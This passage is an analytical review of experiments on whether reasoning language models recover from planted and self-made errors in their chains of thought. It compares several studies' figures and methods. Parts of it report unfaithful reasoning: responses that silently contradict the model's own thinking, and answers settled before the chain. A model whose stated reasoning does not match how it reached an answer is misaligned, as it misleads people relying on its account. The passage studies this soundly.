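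P(at least 5 of 8) = Σ C(8, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(8−k), summed over k = 5 to 8.

For p = 0.8, that is about 94%, and for p = 0.9 it is above 99%. A model could therefore look almost perfect while failing in one continuation out of ten. The measure also counts a right answer as a recovery even when the text never corrects the error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines this pattern.

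The next table instead uses the share of individual continuations that were correct on the mathematics problems, averaged over the nine models. The last column gives the median model's change in chain length, excluding the inserted text.

| Change to the chain | Right answers, change at 10% | Right answers, change at 90% | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct next step, written by another model | 96.0% | 98.5% | +6% |
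| Wrong next step | 95.3% | 98.1% | +16% |
| False mathematical fact | 96.1% | 98.1% | +20% |
| Random characters mixed into one step | 93.0% | 96.7% | +18% |
| Paragraph from Wikipedia | 90.7% | 92.3% | +158% |
| Opening of an unrelated chain of thought | 86.2% | 93.5% | +35% |
| Paraphrase of the whole chain so far | 86.5% | 96.3% | −37% |

The first row is the best available control because the added step was meant to be correct. Models still gave some wrong answers after it, since a model that solves a problem once won't always solve it again. The smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was right in only 85% of its continuations after an early correct step, compared with 82% after an early wrong step and 83% after a false fact. The inserted errors therefore account for at most about three percentage points of its failure rate.

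Across all nine models, the difference was even smaller. An early wrong step lowered performance by less than one percentage point compared with a correct one, and a false fact did not measurably lower it. Irrelevant text lowered performance more than false mathematics did.

### A wrong step and a false fact

Two of the changes roughly match the distinction between computational mistakes and hallucinated steps. An ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was instructed to write both. The "incorrect continuation" had to be a plausible next step that was factually or logically wrong, and the "hallucinated fact" had to be a false theorem, definition or similar statement that looked useful for the problem.

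One problem asks for a two-digit number N that becomes 12 less than 9N when a 5 is placed in front of it. This gives 500 + N = 9N − 12, so N = 64. The inserted false fact was that nine times any two-digit number "is always 10 less than appending the digit 5 in front of it". R1-Distill-Qwen-14B responded with "Wait, no, that's not quite right", restated the problem's condition, and began to write the equation.

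This false fact was easy to reject. It contradicts the question, in which nine times the number is 12 more than the three-digit number, not 10 less. A model that used the false fact as its equation would get 8N = 490 and N = 61.25, which isn't a whole number.

The false facts also didn't replace any information the model needed. Each model had already solved the problem without them, so it could ignore them. A false value that the answer depends on, such as counting a gross as 100 pencils, would be much harder to recover from. The high recovery rate therefore applies to unnecessary false claims and is only weak evidence of how well models recover from gaps in their knowledge.

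The example of a wrong step that von Recum and colleagues give for the two-digit number problem is correct. It sets 500 plus the original number equal to 12 less than nine times the original number, which is the equation above. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct evidently didn't always write a wrong step when asked, so some apparent recoveries in the comparison with wrong steps may have had no error to recover from.

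For all nine models, the chain grew more after a false fact than after a wrong step, though the gap was often only a few percentage points. QwQ-32B's chains grew by 18% after a false fact and 16% after a wrong step, and those of the 1.5-billion-parameter model grew by 66% and 32%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is an outlier, with chains about five times their original length even after a correct step, so its extra text can't be a response to errors.

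A single mistake is also a mild test, given that o1-preview repeated its false count eight times. On the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. As the number of wrong steps rose from one to five, QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 99.1%, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's from 94.2% to 84.9%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's from 63.4% to 45.6%. Repeated insertions substantially lowered the weaker models' accuracy, even though they were separate wrong steps rather than one error restated.

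### Expressions of doubt

The models often reacted to an insertion with phrases like "Wait, no" or "let me check". To measure this, von Recum and colleagues had a language model read the 20 sentences after each change and mark those that suggested a fault in the earlier reasoning. It marked 15.3% of sentences in undisturbed chains. The rate rose sharply right after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. The rise was largest after irrelevant or misleading text.

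The 15.3% probably includes some false alarms. In a check against 400 labelled sentences, the classifier caught nearly all the sentences that expressed doubt but also marked 12% of those that didn't, so the rise in the rate after an insertion is more informative than the rate itself.

Chains that ended in the right answer contained more doubt than those that didn't. That fits the researchers' view of doubt as a recovery mechanism, but the difference is small and could have other causes. Doubt also followed correct insertions. When another model had supplied a valid step for the two-digit problem, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct", tested the step on the number 23, and carried on. The doubt may have been a response to unfamiliar wording as much as to error, and a model's own mistakes wouldn't have unfamiliar wording.

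Paraphrasing gives some evidence in the other direction. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reworded everything the reasoning model had written so far, with instructions to keep all of the content. Only 6.8% of the sentences in the reworded chains expressed doubt. The reasoning models kept this more confident style when they continued, expressing doubt in 7.6% of sentences. Seven of the nine models then wrote shorter chains, three of them about 60% shorter, and accuracy was 9.5 points lower after an early paraphrase than after an early correct step.

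The researchers conclude that removing doubt removes a signal that helps models correct themselves. This is plausible, but paraphrasing changed more than the amount of doubt. The researchers had GPT-5.1 compare 100 of the mathematics paraphrases with the originals, and it judged seven not equivalent, so some reasoning may have been lost. The new wording was also far from the models' usual style. A simple classifier could distinguish paraphrased chains from untouched ones with up to 99.6% accuracy using a model's internal activations. The effect was also far from universal, as QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B still got about 99% of the problems right.

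Adding doubt tests its effect more directly than removing it. On the logic problems, the researchers wrote "Wait" immediately after each change. This raised majority robustness by at most about one percentage point after a false fact, and by slightly less after a wrong step, where there was little room to improve because most of the models already recovered. "Wait" made a large difference only when the inserted text was the opening of an unrelated chain of thought. It then added 20.5 points when the change came early and 6.7 when it came late. Tsui found much larger gains from "Wait", but in ordinary models, which rarely write the word themselves.

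### Which model continues

Recovery could depend on the quality of the reasoning before the error or on the ability of the model that continues after it. To separate these, von Recum and colleagues had one model start a chain, altered it 30% of the way through, and had another model finish it. The table shows majority robustness for each combination of starting and finishing model.

| Model that finished the chain | Started by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Started by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Started by QwQ-32B |
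|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

The model that finishes the chain matters far more than the model that starts it. When QwQ-32B started the chain, the smallest model's result rose by only about two points, to 67%. When QwQ-32B finished the chain, it reached about 98% on average, whichever model had started. However, these figures reflect general ability as well as recovery, because the smallest model would also make mistakes in an undisturbed chain.

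### Whole passages of unhelpful thought

Yang and colleagues inserted four kinds of unhelpful thoughts before the model had written any reasoning of its own. They used 2,064 questions from five collections covering mathematics, science and programming. Most of the results are for five models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output.

| Kind of thought | How the researchers made it | Example |
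|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Combined common filler phrases by hand | "Let me think. I know the answer to this." (shortened) |
| Irrelevant | Took a model's reasoning about a different question | A passage on photosynthesis in answer to an algebra problem |
| Misdirecting | Had o4-mini alter the question, then took a model's reasoning about the altered version | A solution for p(6) when the question asks for p(8) |
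| Incorrect | Took a wrong solution by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | A full solution that gives p(8) as 1/9 when it is 3/56 |

The researchers cut some irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts to 10%, 33% or 66% of their length. They always left the reasoning open, so the model could keep thinking and change course.

They first asked the models to judge the same thoughts without inserting them into the models' own reasoning. The larger models identified irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly, and most models also did well on uninformative and misdirecting ones. Incorrect thoughts were much harder to identify. The models were often better at solving a question than at telling whether a given solution was wrong, and they were more likely to accept a correct solution than to reject an incorrect one.

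Every model averaged above 70% accuracy without inserted thoughts, but accuracy fell when any of the four kinds was inserted into the model's own reasoning. Irrelevant thoughts, incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting thoughts caused the largest losses. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy, which would reduce a score of 80% to about 6%. So a model can recognise that a passage answers the wrong question and still fail to abandon it once the passage is part of its reasoning.

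Unexpectedly, after short irrelevant thoughts, cut to 10% of their length, the smallest R1-trained model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Small models also did relatively well in two other families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep. The larger models were more likely to continue in line with the text they were given, which is normally useful but here kept them on the wrong question.

Yang and colleagues read 30 successes and 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model after short irrelevant thoughts were inserted into its reasoning. In 16 of the successes, the model detected during its reasoning that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it didn't detect this during its reasoning but worked out the right answer in the final response, and the other five were lucky guesses.

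In 29 of the 30 failures, the model re-examined its work at least once, but it checked a detail of the irrelevant solution without comparing that solution with the question. o1-preview did something similar when it kept rearranging its pairs of letters to fit a count of 22. In both cases, reconsidering a step helped only when the model went back to the prompt.

Explicit cues to reconsider didn't fully restore the models' accuracy. An instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the inserted thought helped more, raising accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts and by 2 to 13 points for the rest. Even then, accuracy after those two kinds of thought was at best about half of the models' accuracy when they solved the questions from scratch.

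### Why the results differ

The amount of wrong text inserted is a likely cause of the disagreement. Von Recum and colleagues added a single wrong step or false fact, while Yang and colleagues inserted up to a complete wrong solution, sometimes ending with a line headed "Final Answer". To recover from that, a model has to reopen a problem that looks finished. After a single wrong step, it still has work to do and may run into a contradiction. The choice of models can't explain the disagreement, because four of the R1-trained models appear in both experiments.

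The two experiments also differed in the text surrounding the error. In the first, the model had at least 10%, and sometimes 90%, of its own successful reasoning before the error. In the second, it had only the question and the unhelpful thought. Von Recum and colleagues object that the second setup is less realistic and closer to an attack on the model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that studying a model's natural mistakes would be closer to everyday use, but say that such mistakes are hard to locate or even define. They also note that web searches and other tools can bring outside text into a model's reasoning.

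Who wrote the text matters less than these differences might suggest. QwQ-32B recovered nearly as well when another model had started the chain as when it had started the chain itself. Those chains addressed the right problem and led towards the right answer, unlike the passages used by Yang and colleagues. The lack of sound reasoning to return to therefore explains the poor recovery from those passages better than the mere fact that the model had not written them.

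The two experiments agree more closely on irrelevant text. When von Recum and colleagues inserted one sentence from an unrelated chain at the 10% point, EXAONE-Deep-32B got 48.7% of its continuations right, compared with 99.3% after a false fact. The R1-trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 94.9%, 91.8% and 94.1%, so the larger models did no better here either. But these models lost far less accuracy than they did with the longer passages inserted at the start.

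The choice of problems probably contributed as well, because Yang and colleagues included questions that the models couldn't reliably solve. They measured losses against each model's normal score, so difficulty alone doesn't explain them, but a model may be less able to replace a wrong solution when it can't reliably solve the problem itself.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, provide some evidence that a model is less likely to recover from a wrong step on tasks that are hard for it, even among problems it has solved. They put an error into one step of chains that had led to right answers and had the same model continue. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, which is not a reasoning model. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K's word problems (where the model's normal accuracy was 86.5%), 22.3% on MMLU's exam questions (74.8%), and 40.9% on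 BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (57.9%).

Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the variation to difficulty and very little to the type of error, but some of their figures suggest that the type matters more. On multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, altered numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of continuations, while false claims in words did so in at most 24.2%. A wrong number enters the next calculation directly, whereas a model can often ignore a false remark. In a small reasoning model trained on R1's output, both types of error spread less, and difficulty made less difference.

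### Which experiment is closer to the cipher

Von Recum and colleagues' design is closer to the cipher transcript. o1-preview had already found the right rule when it miscounted the last word, so its mistake was a local error in its own mostly sound reasoning, not a finished solution to a different puzzle that someone had given it.

Planted errors are an imperfect match for the cipher example because o1-preview made its error itself. It then wrote 22 again, possibly for the same reason. A planted step comes from outside the model, so R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had no particular tendency to repeat the false fact about multiples of nine after it was inserted. The model had also already solved the problem by a route that avoided that fact. Recovery rates from planted errors therefore probably overstate how often a model recovers from its own mistakes.

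The second experiment is the better comparison for part of the transcript, though. While o1-preview kept its false count, it mostly doubted details that depended on that count. This resembles the failures in which a model kept checking an answer to the wrong question.

### Errors in the history of a long task

A wrong statement can also come from earlier in a conversation. Sinha and colleagues planted errors in a model's earlier answers in the running-total task, which made its later additions less accurate. They compared this effect in models with and without thinking.

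Among models run without thinking, greater size largely removed the effect of conversation length but not that of earlier errors. The largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Prompting ordinary models to write a chain of thought didn't remove the effect of earlier errors.

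Qwen3 models with thinking switched on stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models more toward solving the task than toward continuing the pattern in the text. Alternatively, the models may have been less exposed to the errors, because the software deletes the reasoning from previous turns and each turn starts with a fresh chain of thought. The researchers found no references to the earlier answers in these chains, which suggests that the models avoided the planted errors and never had to correct them.

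Asking models to correct the history worked less well. The researchers told them to check the previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma 3 models that wrote a chain of thought improved at first, but the extra text filled the context window, and their accuracy then fell more steeply. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking old sums.

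Deleting older turns helped models without any extra thinking, because fewer of their past mistakes remained in the context. This suits a running total, where the next step needs only the latest figure and one new number. It would be risky in a task like the cipher, where o1-preview had to go back to the beginning of the text to find the letters it had miscounted.

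## Right answers after errors that were never corrected

Most experiments with planted errors count a right final answer as a recovery. But a model can also answer correctly without repairing the error, if its answer never depended on the faulty step. An early test of this, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues, 2023), added mistakes to a model's chain of thought, or cut the chain short, and measured how far performance dropped. If the answer stays the same after such changes, it probably didn't depend on the written reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) cites this work for cases where larger models did not use their own chains.

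Reasoning models allow a more detailed test because they write out their thinking before responding to the user. The thinking usually reaches its own conclusion, so researchers can check whether the response agrees with it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues did this in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*.

### Twenty dollars in the thinking, eighteen in the answer

Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 write the opening of a solution to each problem in GSM8K and in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Each opening ended right after its one arithmetic mistake. They put this opening at the start of a model's thinking, let the model finish both texts, and used a small checking model to score the two conclusions. They tested Qwen3-4B and three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

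In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted opening contains the error 3 + 4 = 6. The 32-billion-parameter model continued with 16 − 6 = 10 eggs and ended its thinking with $20. In its response, it reworked the problem as 3 + 4 = 7 and 16 − 7 = 9, and gave the right answer, $18. The model didn't mention the disagreement in either its thinking or its response.

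On GSM8K-Error, the altered version of GSM8K, the R1-trained models gave the right answer after wrong thinking in 55% to 78% of cases. Their thinking reached the right answer in under 6% of cases. On MATH500-Error, they gave the right answer after wrong thinking in 41% to 59% of cases.

Qwen3-4B more often corrected the thinking, which ended with the right answer in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K-Error and 81.9% on MATH500-Error. It gave a right answer after wrong thinking in 20.1% of cases on GSM8K-Error. For MATH500-Error, the paper reports this figure as 10.8% in one place and 5.8% in another.

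The researchers call a right answer after wrong thinking "hidden self-correction". These cases are silent recoveries, much like the ones Yee and colleagues call unfaithful. "Hidden" is a little misleading here, because the response in the egg problem contains every step of a correct solution, starting with 3 + 4 = 7, and omits only a statement that the thinking was wrong. The researchers' "explicit" corrections also aren't necessarily explicit recoveries, because the scoring checks only whether the thinking ended with the right answer.

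### Memory or a fresh solution

To test whether the models had remembered GSM8K answers from training, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new numbers, names and settings. The R1-trained models still gave right answers after wrong thinking in 69% to 72% of cases, and Qwen3-4B did so in 49%, more than twice its original rate. These results rule out remembered answers as the main explanation. The models could still have recognised familiar types of problem, since the rewrites kept the original solution steps.

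The response might also ignore the thinking and solve the problem again. To test this, the researchers removed the question in one version, leaving only the faulty thinking, and in another they made the response begin with "Based on my thinking above,". In a third version, they ended the thinking right after the planted mistake. The table shows how often each model answered correctly after wrong thinking on GSM8K-Error.

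| Model | Standard test | Question removed | Response refers to the thinking | Thinking ends at the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 12.1% | 12.2% | 80.5% |
| R1-trained, 8B | 55.1% | 41.4% | 31.6% | 67.3% |
| R1-trained, 14B | 77.4% | 62.0% | 55.3% | 77.6% |
| R1-trained, 32B | 74.0% | 66.8% | 62.6% | 80.1% |

Phan and colleagues conclude that the models don't simply bypass the faulty thinking, but removing the question doesn't remove the information needed to solve the problem. In the egg example, the thinking still contains the 16 eggs, the three for breakfast, the four for baking and the $2 price. The model calculated the answer from those numbers in its response.

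The opening phrase is also a weak control, because a response can begin with "Based on my thinking above," and still calculate 3 + 4 = 7, as the published example does. On MATH500-Error, the phrase lowered the rate from 58.2% to 32.6% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 53.8% to 32.2% for the largest, which is more than the slight drop the paper describes.

The last column of the table is consistent with the model producing a fresh solution. On these easy problems, Qwen3-4B answered correctly in 80.5% of cases when its thinking stopped at the mistake, but in only about 63% (42.7% + 20.1%) when it could continue thinking.

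The model doesn't need to detect an error to solve the problem afresh, either. When the largest model was given the egg problem with no planted mistake, it also worked through every step again, so it seems to recalculate as a normal part of writing a response.

A stricter test would remove both the question and the numbers behind the mistake, leaving only "she uses 6 eggs, so 10 are left". The model would then have nothing from which to calculate the 7. Every mistake in this experiment was computational, so the high recovery rates apply only to errors that a model can fix by recalculating.

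### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues also looked for a trace of error detection inside the models. At each layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers called activations. For 1,000 GSM8K training problems, the researchers compared a run with correct thinking to a run with wrong thinking, where both had ended in the right answer. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each response and took the mean difference between the runs:

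v = average over problems of (h_wrong thinking − h_correct thinking).

They call v the *critique vector*. To see what it might represent, they calculated which tokens it makes more likely. In the largest model, these included "Wait" and "however", and in Qwen3-4B they included "wrongly" and "Nope".

They then steered each model by adding αv to the activations at one layer while the model was writing. A positive α should make the model more critical, and a negative α less so. On GSM8K-Error, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% with α = 1, and fell to just above 50% with α = −1. On BIG-Bench Mistake, positive steering raised the four models' accuracy by 1.3 to 7.3 percentage points and negative steering lowered it by 1.7 to 5.1. Steering with the model's representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect.

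The results on ordinary problems are weaker. The paper describes consistent gains, but positive steering lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 71.3% to 70.3%. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-4B did better with negative steering (50.0%) than with none (46.7%), a difference of one problem in 30. The paper also doesn't explain why Qwen3-4B's score on unaltered GSM8K without steering is 57.7% in the steering results but 96.0% elsewhere.

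It's also unclear what the vector represents, because the two groups of runs differ both in whether the thinking was wrong and in whether the response had to depart from it. To separate these differences, the researchers took a classifier trained to distinguish the two groups and applied it to runs in which both the thinking and the answer were wrong. It labelled 64% to 68% of these failures as recoveries, which the researchers treat as close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the classifier almost never confused ordinary runs with recoveries, so if it detected only recovery, it should have labelled far fewer failures as recoveries. It probably responds partly to the faulty thinking.

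A new classifier, trained to distinguish recoveries from failures, gives better evidence. Although both groups contained planted mistakes, it ranked a random recovery above a random failure 89% to 99% of the time on GSM8K, compared with 50% for guessing. However, it used activations from the responses. A recovered response contradicts the thinking and a failed one usually repeats it, so the classifier may be detecting the result of the recalculation rather than its cause.

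Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar signal for models' own errors but couldn't use it to repair those errors. On the same ranking measure, a classifier that read the activations of Qwen2.5-3B scored 95% at predicting which chains ended in a wrong answer. From the first step alone, it scored 79%, compared with 59% for a classifier that read only the text.

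Yuan and colleagues then tried to steer two ordinary models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, away from the activations associated with error. The changes in accuracy ranged from −6 to +4 percentage points. Always asking for a second attempt lowered accuracy by 3 points. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". This doesn't directly contradict Phan and colleagues, who steered reasoning models with a different vector, but it does show that a model's activations can indicate an error that the model doesn't correct.

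### Errors the models made unaided

Phan and colleagues also scored the thinking and the answer separately without planting any mistakes. The models then rarely reached a right answer after wrong thinking. It happened on 1.9% of GSM8K problems for the 8-billion-parameter model and less than 1% in every other case. The researchers write that the models hardly ever fix faulty thinking when no errors are planted.

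Those percentages are shares of all problems, most of which the models solved without reaching a wrong conclusion. To find out how often they recovered, we have to divide by the cases where the thinking ended wrong. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that gives

1.9 / (1.9 + 15.6) = 1.9 / 17.5 ≈ 11%.

| Model, on unaltered GSM8K | Thinking wrong, answer wrong | Thinking wrong, answer right | Share of wrong thinking followed by a right answer |
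|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.9% | 0.2% | 5% |
| R1-trained, 8B | 15.6% | 1.9% | 11% |
| R1-trained, 14B | 6.8% | 0.5% | 7% |
| R1-trained, 32B | 5.0% | 0.5% | 9% |

The last column is approximate because the published figures are rounded and the counts are small. For example, the largest model's 0.2% on MATH500 represents one problem.

When recoveries are counted as a share of wrong conclusions, the largest model therefore recovered from planted errors about eight times as often as from natural ones. Comparing 74.0% with 0.5% gives a ratio of about 150 to one, which makes the gap look much larger than it is.

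The rest of the gap may come from differences between the problems. The researchers planted mistakes in every problem, including those the models find easy, and a model that can add 3 and 4 will usually get 7 when it tries again. When a model's own thinking ends wrong, the problem is more likely to be one it can't solve, and a fresh solution may repeat the same mistake. So the gap doesn't show that planted errors trigger a special ability to correct. The figures also leave out errors a model made and repaired before its thinking ended, because those cases count as correct thinking.

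### Ignored, corrected or followed

Jia and Mu found that planted errors spread more on harder tasks. They also divided the recoveries into *bypass*, in which the model continues as if the step had never been changed, and *self-correction*, in which it points out the problem. The table compares Gemma-2-9B-IT with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output.

| Model | Questions | Bypass | Self-correction | Propagation |
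|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | GSM8K | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | MMLU | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | BIG-Bench Hard | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| R1-trained, 7B | GSM8K | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| R1-trained, 7B | MMLU | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| R1-trained, 7B | BIG-Bench Hard | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

Jia and Mu conclude that the chain is "decorative" on easy tasks and becomes "load-bearing" on hard ones, where the model follows even a wrong chain. The pattern also appears within MMLU, whose questions share one format. Gemma's propagation rate ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts. Factual questions often give the model nothing to recalculate from, which may have contributed to the high rate on global facts, though the subject may simply have been hard for Gemma.

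"Decorative" overstates the evidence, however. A bypass shows only that the model didn't use the altered step. The model may still have used the correct steps before that one, and it went on to write new ones.

The split between bypass and self-correction is also unreliable. A language model assigned the labels, and when Jia and Mu varied its instructions, the share of recoveries labelled bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people labelled 500 continuations and agreed on 97.4% of them, but their agreed labels matched the published ones on only 76.0%. Most of the mismatches were cases published as self-correction that both people labelled bypass, so the true rate of explicit recovery is probably lower than the rate in the table.

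Another reason for caution about the R1-trained model's results is that Jia and Mu altered steps in its response, after its thinking had ended. If the thinking was still in the text, the model had a complete earlier solution to draw on. In Phan and colleagues' experiment, the mistake was in the thinking, so the model could recover only in the response.

### Answers settled before the reasoning

A wrong step can also have no effect because the model's answer was already set. Cox and colleagues looked for such answers in five ordinary models, using yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, logical deduction, social behavior and sports. They recorded each model's activations just before its chain of thought began and tested whether those activations predicted the final answer.

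They did so almost perfectly on the questions about anachronisms and social behavior, scoring 0.99 or higher on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On logical deduction, the scores were between 0.69 and 0.88. Writing a chain also helped most on deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. On anachronisms, accuracy rose only from 87.4% to 87.8%. These models seem to have worked out much of the answer during the chain on deduction, and before it on anachronisms.

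The researchers then replaced the chain of thought in correct solutions with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. When they instead supplied a chain that argued for the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. So a model that doesn't need a chain of thought to answer a question may still follow a misleading one.

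Adding the activations associated with the opposite answer often changed the model's answer, and sometimes its stated reasons. In one case, a model that had correctly rejected a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw now accepted it, and wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. The Messi case shows how an answer the model already favors can lead it to hallucinate a supporting step. There is then little to prompt a correction, because the step supports that answer.

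Cox and colleagues also suggest that a model that was confident in an answer before it started writing may do better to return to that answer than to follow a mistake in its chain. This helps only if the early answer was right. It is less certain that reasoning models return to early answers, because in the one they tested, Cox and colleagues could sometimes predict the answer in advance but had little success in changing it.

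### What a right answer can show

In the pencil problem, a chain has recovered if it replaces 38 with 36 and uses 36 in the next step to reach 41. Such corrections also seem to matter when the errors are the model's own. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that among chains with at least one detected failure, self-correction was associated with a 39-point higher rate of right answers. This is a correlation, and models may correct themselves more often on problems they can already solve.

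If the thinking ends with 43 and the response then calculates 36 + 5 = 41, the model has recovered without correcting its thinking. The answer didn't use the faulty part of the thinking, though the model may have taken the 12 and the 5 from the rest of it. We have good evidence that the model didn't need the thinking at all only if it gives the same answer with the thinking removed.

A right answer can also follow a wrong step that the model did use. If the question were only whether the shop has more than 40 pencils, both 43 and 41 would lead to "yes", so the model could answer correctly without fixing its error. This also happens when no errors are planted. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard physics questions, and found 24 with a right answer and at least one false step.

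In eight of the 24 cases, the model repaired the error or made it in a line of reasoning that it later dropped. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't affect the result. In the last two, the argument for the answer itself failed. One of those questions asked how many values in a set are below 14. The model wrongly claimed that two of them, about 11.79 and 11.85, were equal, but its count was right because both are below 14. The researchers used their own judgement to assign these categories, and in 16 of the 24 cases they also had to decide where the error was. Even so, at most a third of these right answers followed a repair, so counting all 24 as recoveries would have at least tripled the apparent rate.

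## How often models repair errors they made themselves

Phan and colleagues' figures for unaided errors leave out errors that a model repairs while it is still thinking. These repairs are hard to count because nobody knows in advance where a model's own errors are. Researchers can more easily look for answers to the whole question, because a program can check each one against the answer key.

### From the first answer to the last

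*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 chains of thought on five sets of math problems, from the fairly easy Math500 to the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. Another language model listed every line in the chains that gave a candidate answer. People checked 426 of these entries and judged 94% correct.

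Reasoning models often continue their chain of thought after reaching an answer. Kang and colleagues call everything after the first candidate answer "reflection" and compare each candidate with the next. For example, if the pencil shop's correct total is 41 and a chain gives 43, 43, 41 and 41, it repeats a wrong answer, corrects it, and then repeats the right one.

The answer stayed the same in more than 90% of these comparisons, and for most models it changed from wrong to right in less than 2%. Depending on the model, reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Kang and colleagues conclude that reflection mostly confirms answers and rarely corrects them.

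But the 2% isn't a repair rate, because most first answers are right and leave nothing to repair. Suppose 100 chains contain five candidate answers each, which gives 400 comparisons. If 20 chains start with a wrong answer and three of them recover, fewer than 1% of the comparisons show a correction, even though the model repaired 15% of its wrong first answers.

The count of confirmations also includes repetition. The instructions for listing candidates required listing every line that states the answer, even if an earlier line already gave it. A chain that contains "so the total is 41" and then a boxed 41 would count as having confirmed its answer, even if the model checked nothing in between.

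### The repair rate among wrong answers

The accuracy of the first and final answers allows a better estimate. If we divide the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong, we get a net repair rate:

(final accuracy − first accuracy) / (100% − first accuracy).

For Qwen3-8B, this is (84.7 − 81.2) / (100 − 81.2), or about 19%. This rate is net of right answers that the model later changed to wrong ones, so the model repaired at least this share of its wrong first answers.

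| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Net repair rate, all five collections | Net repair rate, Math500 | Net repair rate, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 45% | 8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 38% | 2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 29% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 67% | 9% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 34% | 8% |
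| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 33% | 10% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 50% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 67% | 3% |

The models repaired far more of their wrong answers on Math500 than on the harder AIME, where a wrong answer is less likely to be a slip and may mean that the model can't solve the problem.

The Math500 rates are rough, though. DeepSeek-R1-0528 gave only 24 wrong first answers there, about 5% of the total, and the model that listed the candidates made errors in about 6% of its entries. If the listing model mistook an intermediate result for an answer, ordinary progress through the problem would look like a repair.

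*REIN* (2026) counts repairs and losses separately for a method in which a model reflects on a draft answer and can decline to answer. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). There were over three times as many right drafts as wrong ones, so even at this low rate the model lost about one right answer for every four it gained.

Kang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B without reflection by stopping it at its first candidate answer. This reduced token use by 29.9% and lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, which they call a modest drop. The error rate rose by a quarter, from 15.3% to 19.1%, and on Math500 it more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. Late repairs are a small part of all reflection, but they prevent a substantial share of the errors that would otherwise remain.

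### Repairs before the first answer

These rates exclude repairs made before the first candidate answer. In the cipher transcript, o1-preview counted the letters again before it had decoded the last word, so it had no complete answer yet. By Kang and colleagues' measure, it got the answer right on its first try and had nothing to correct.

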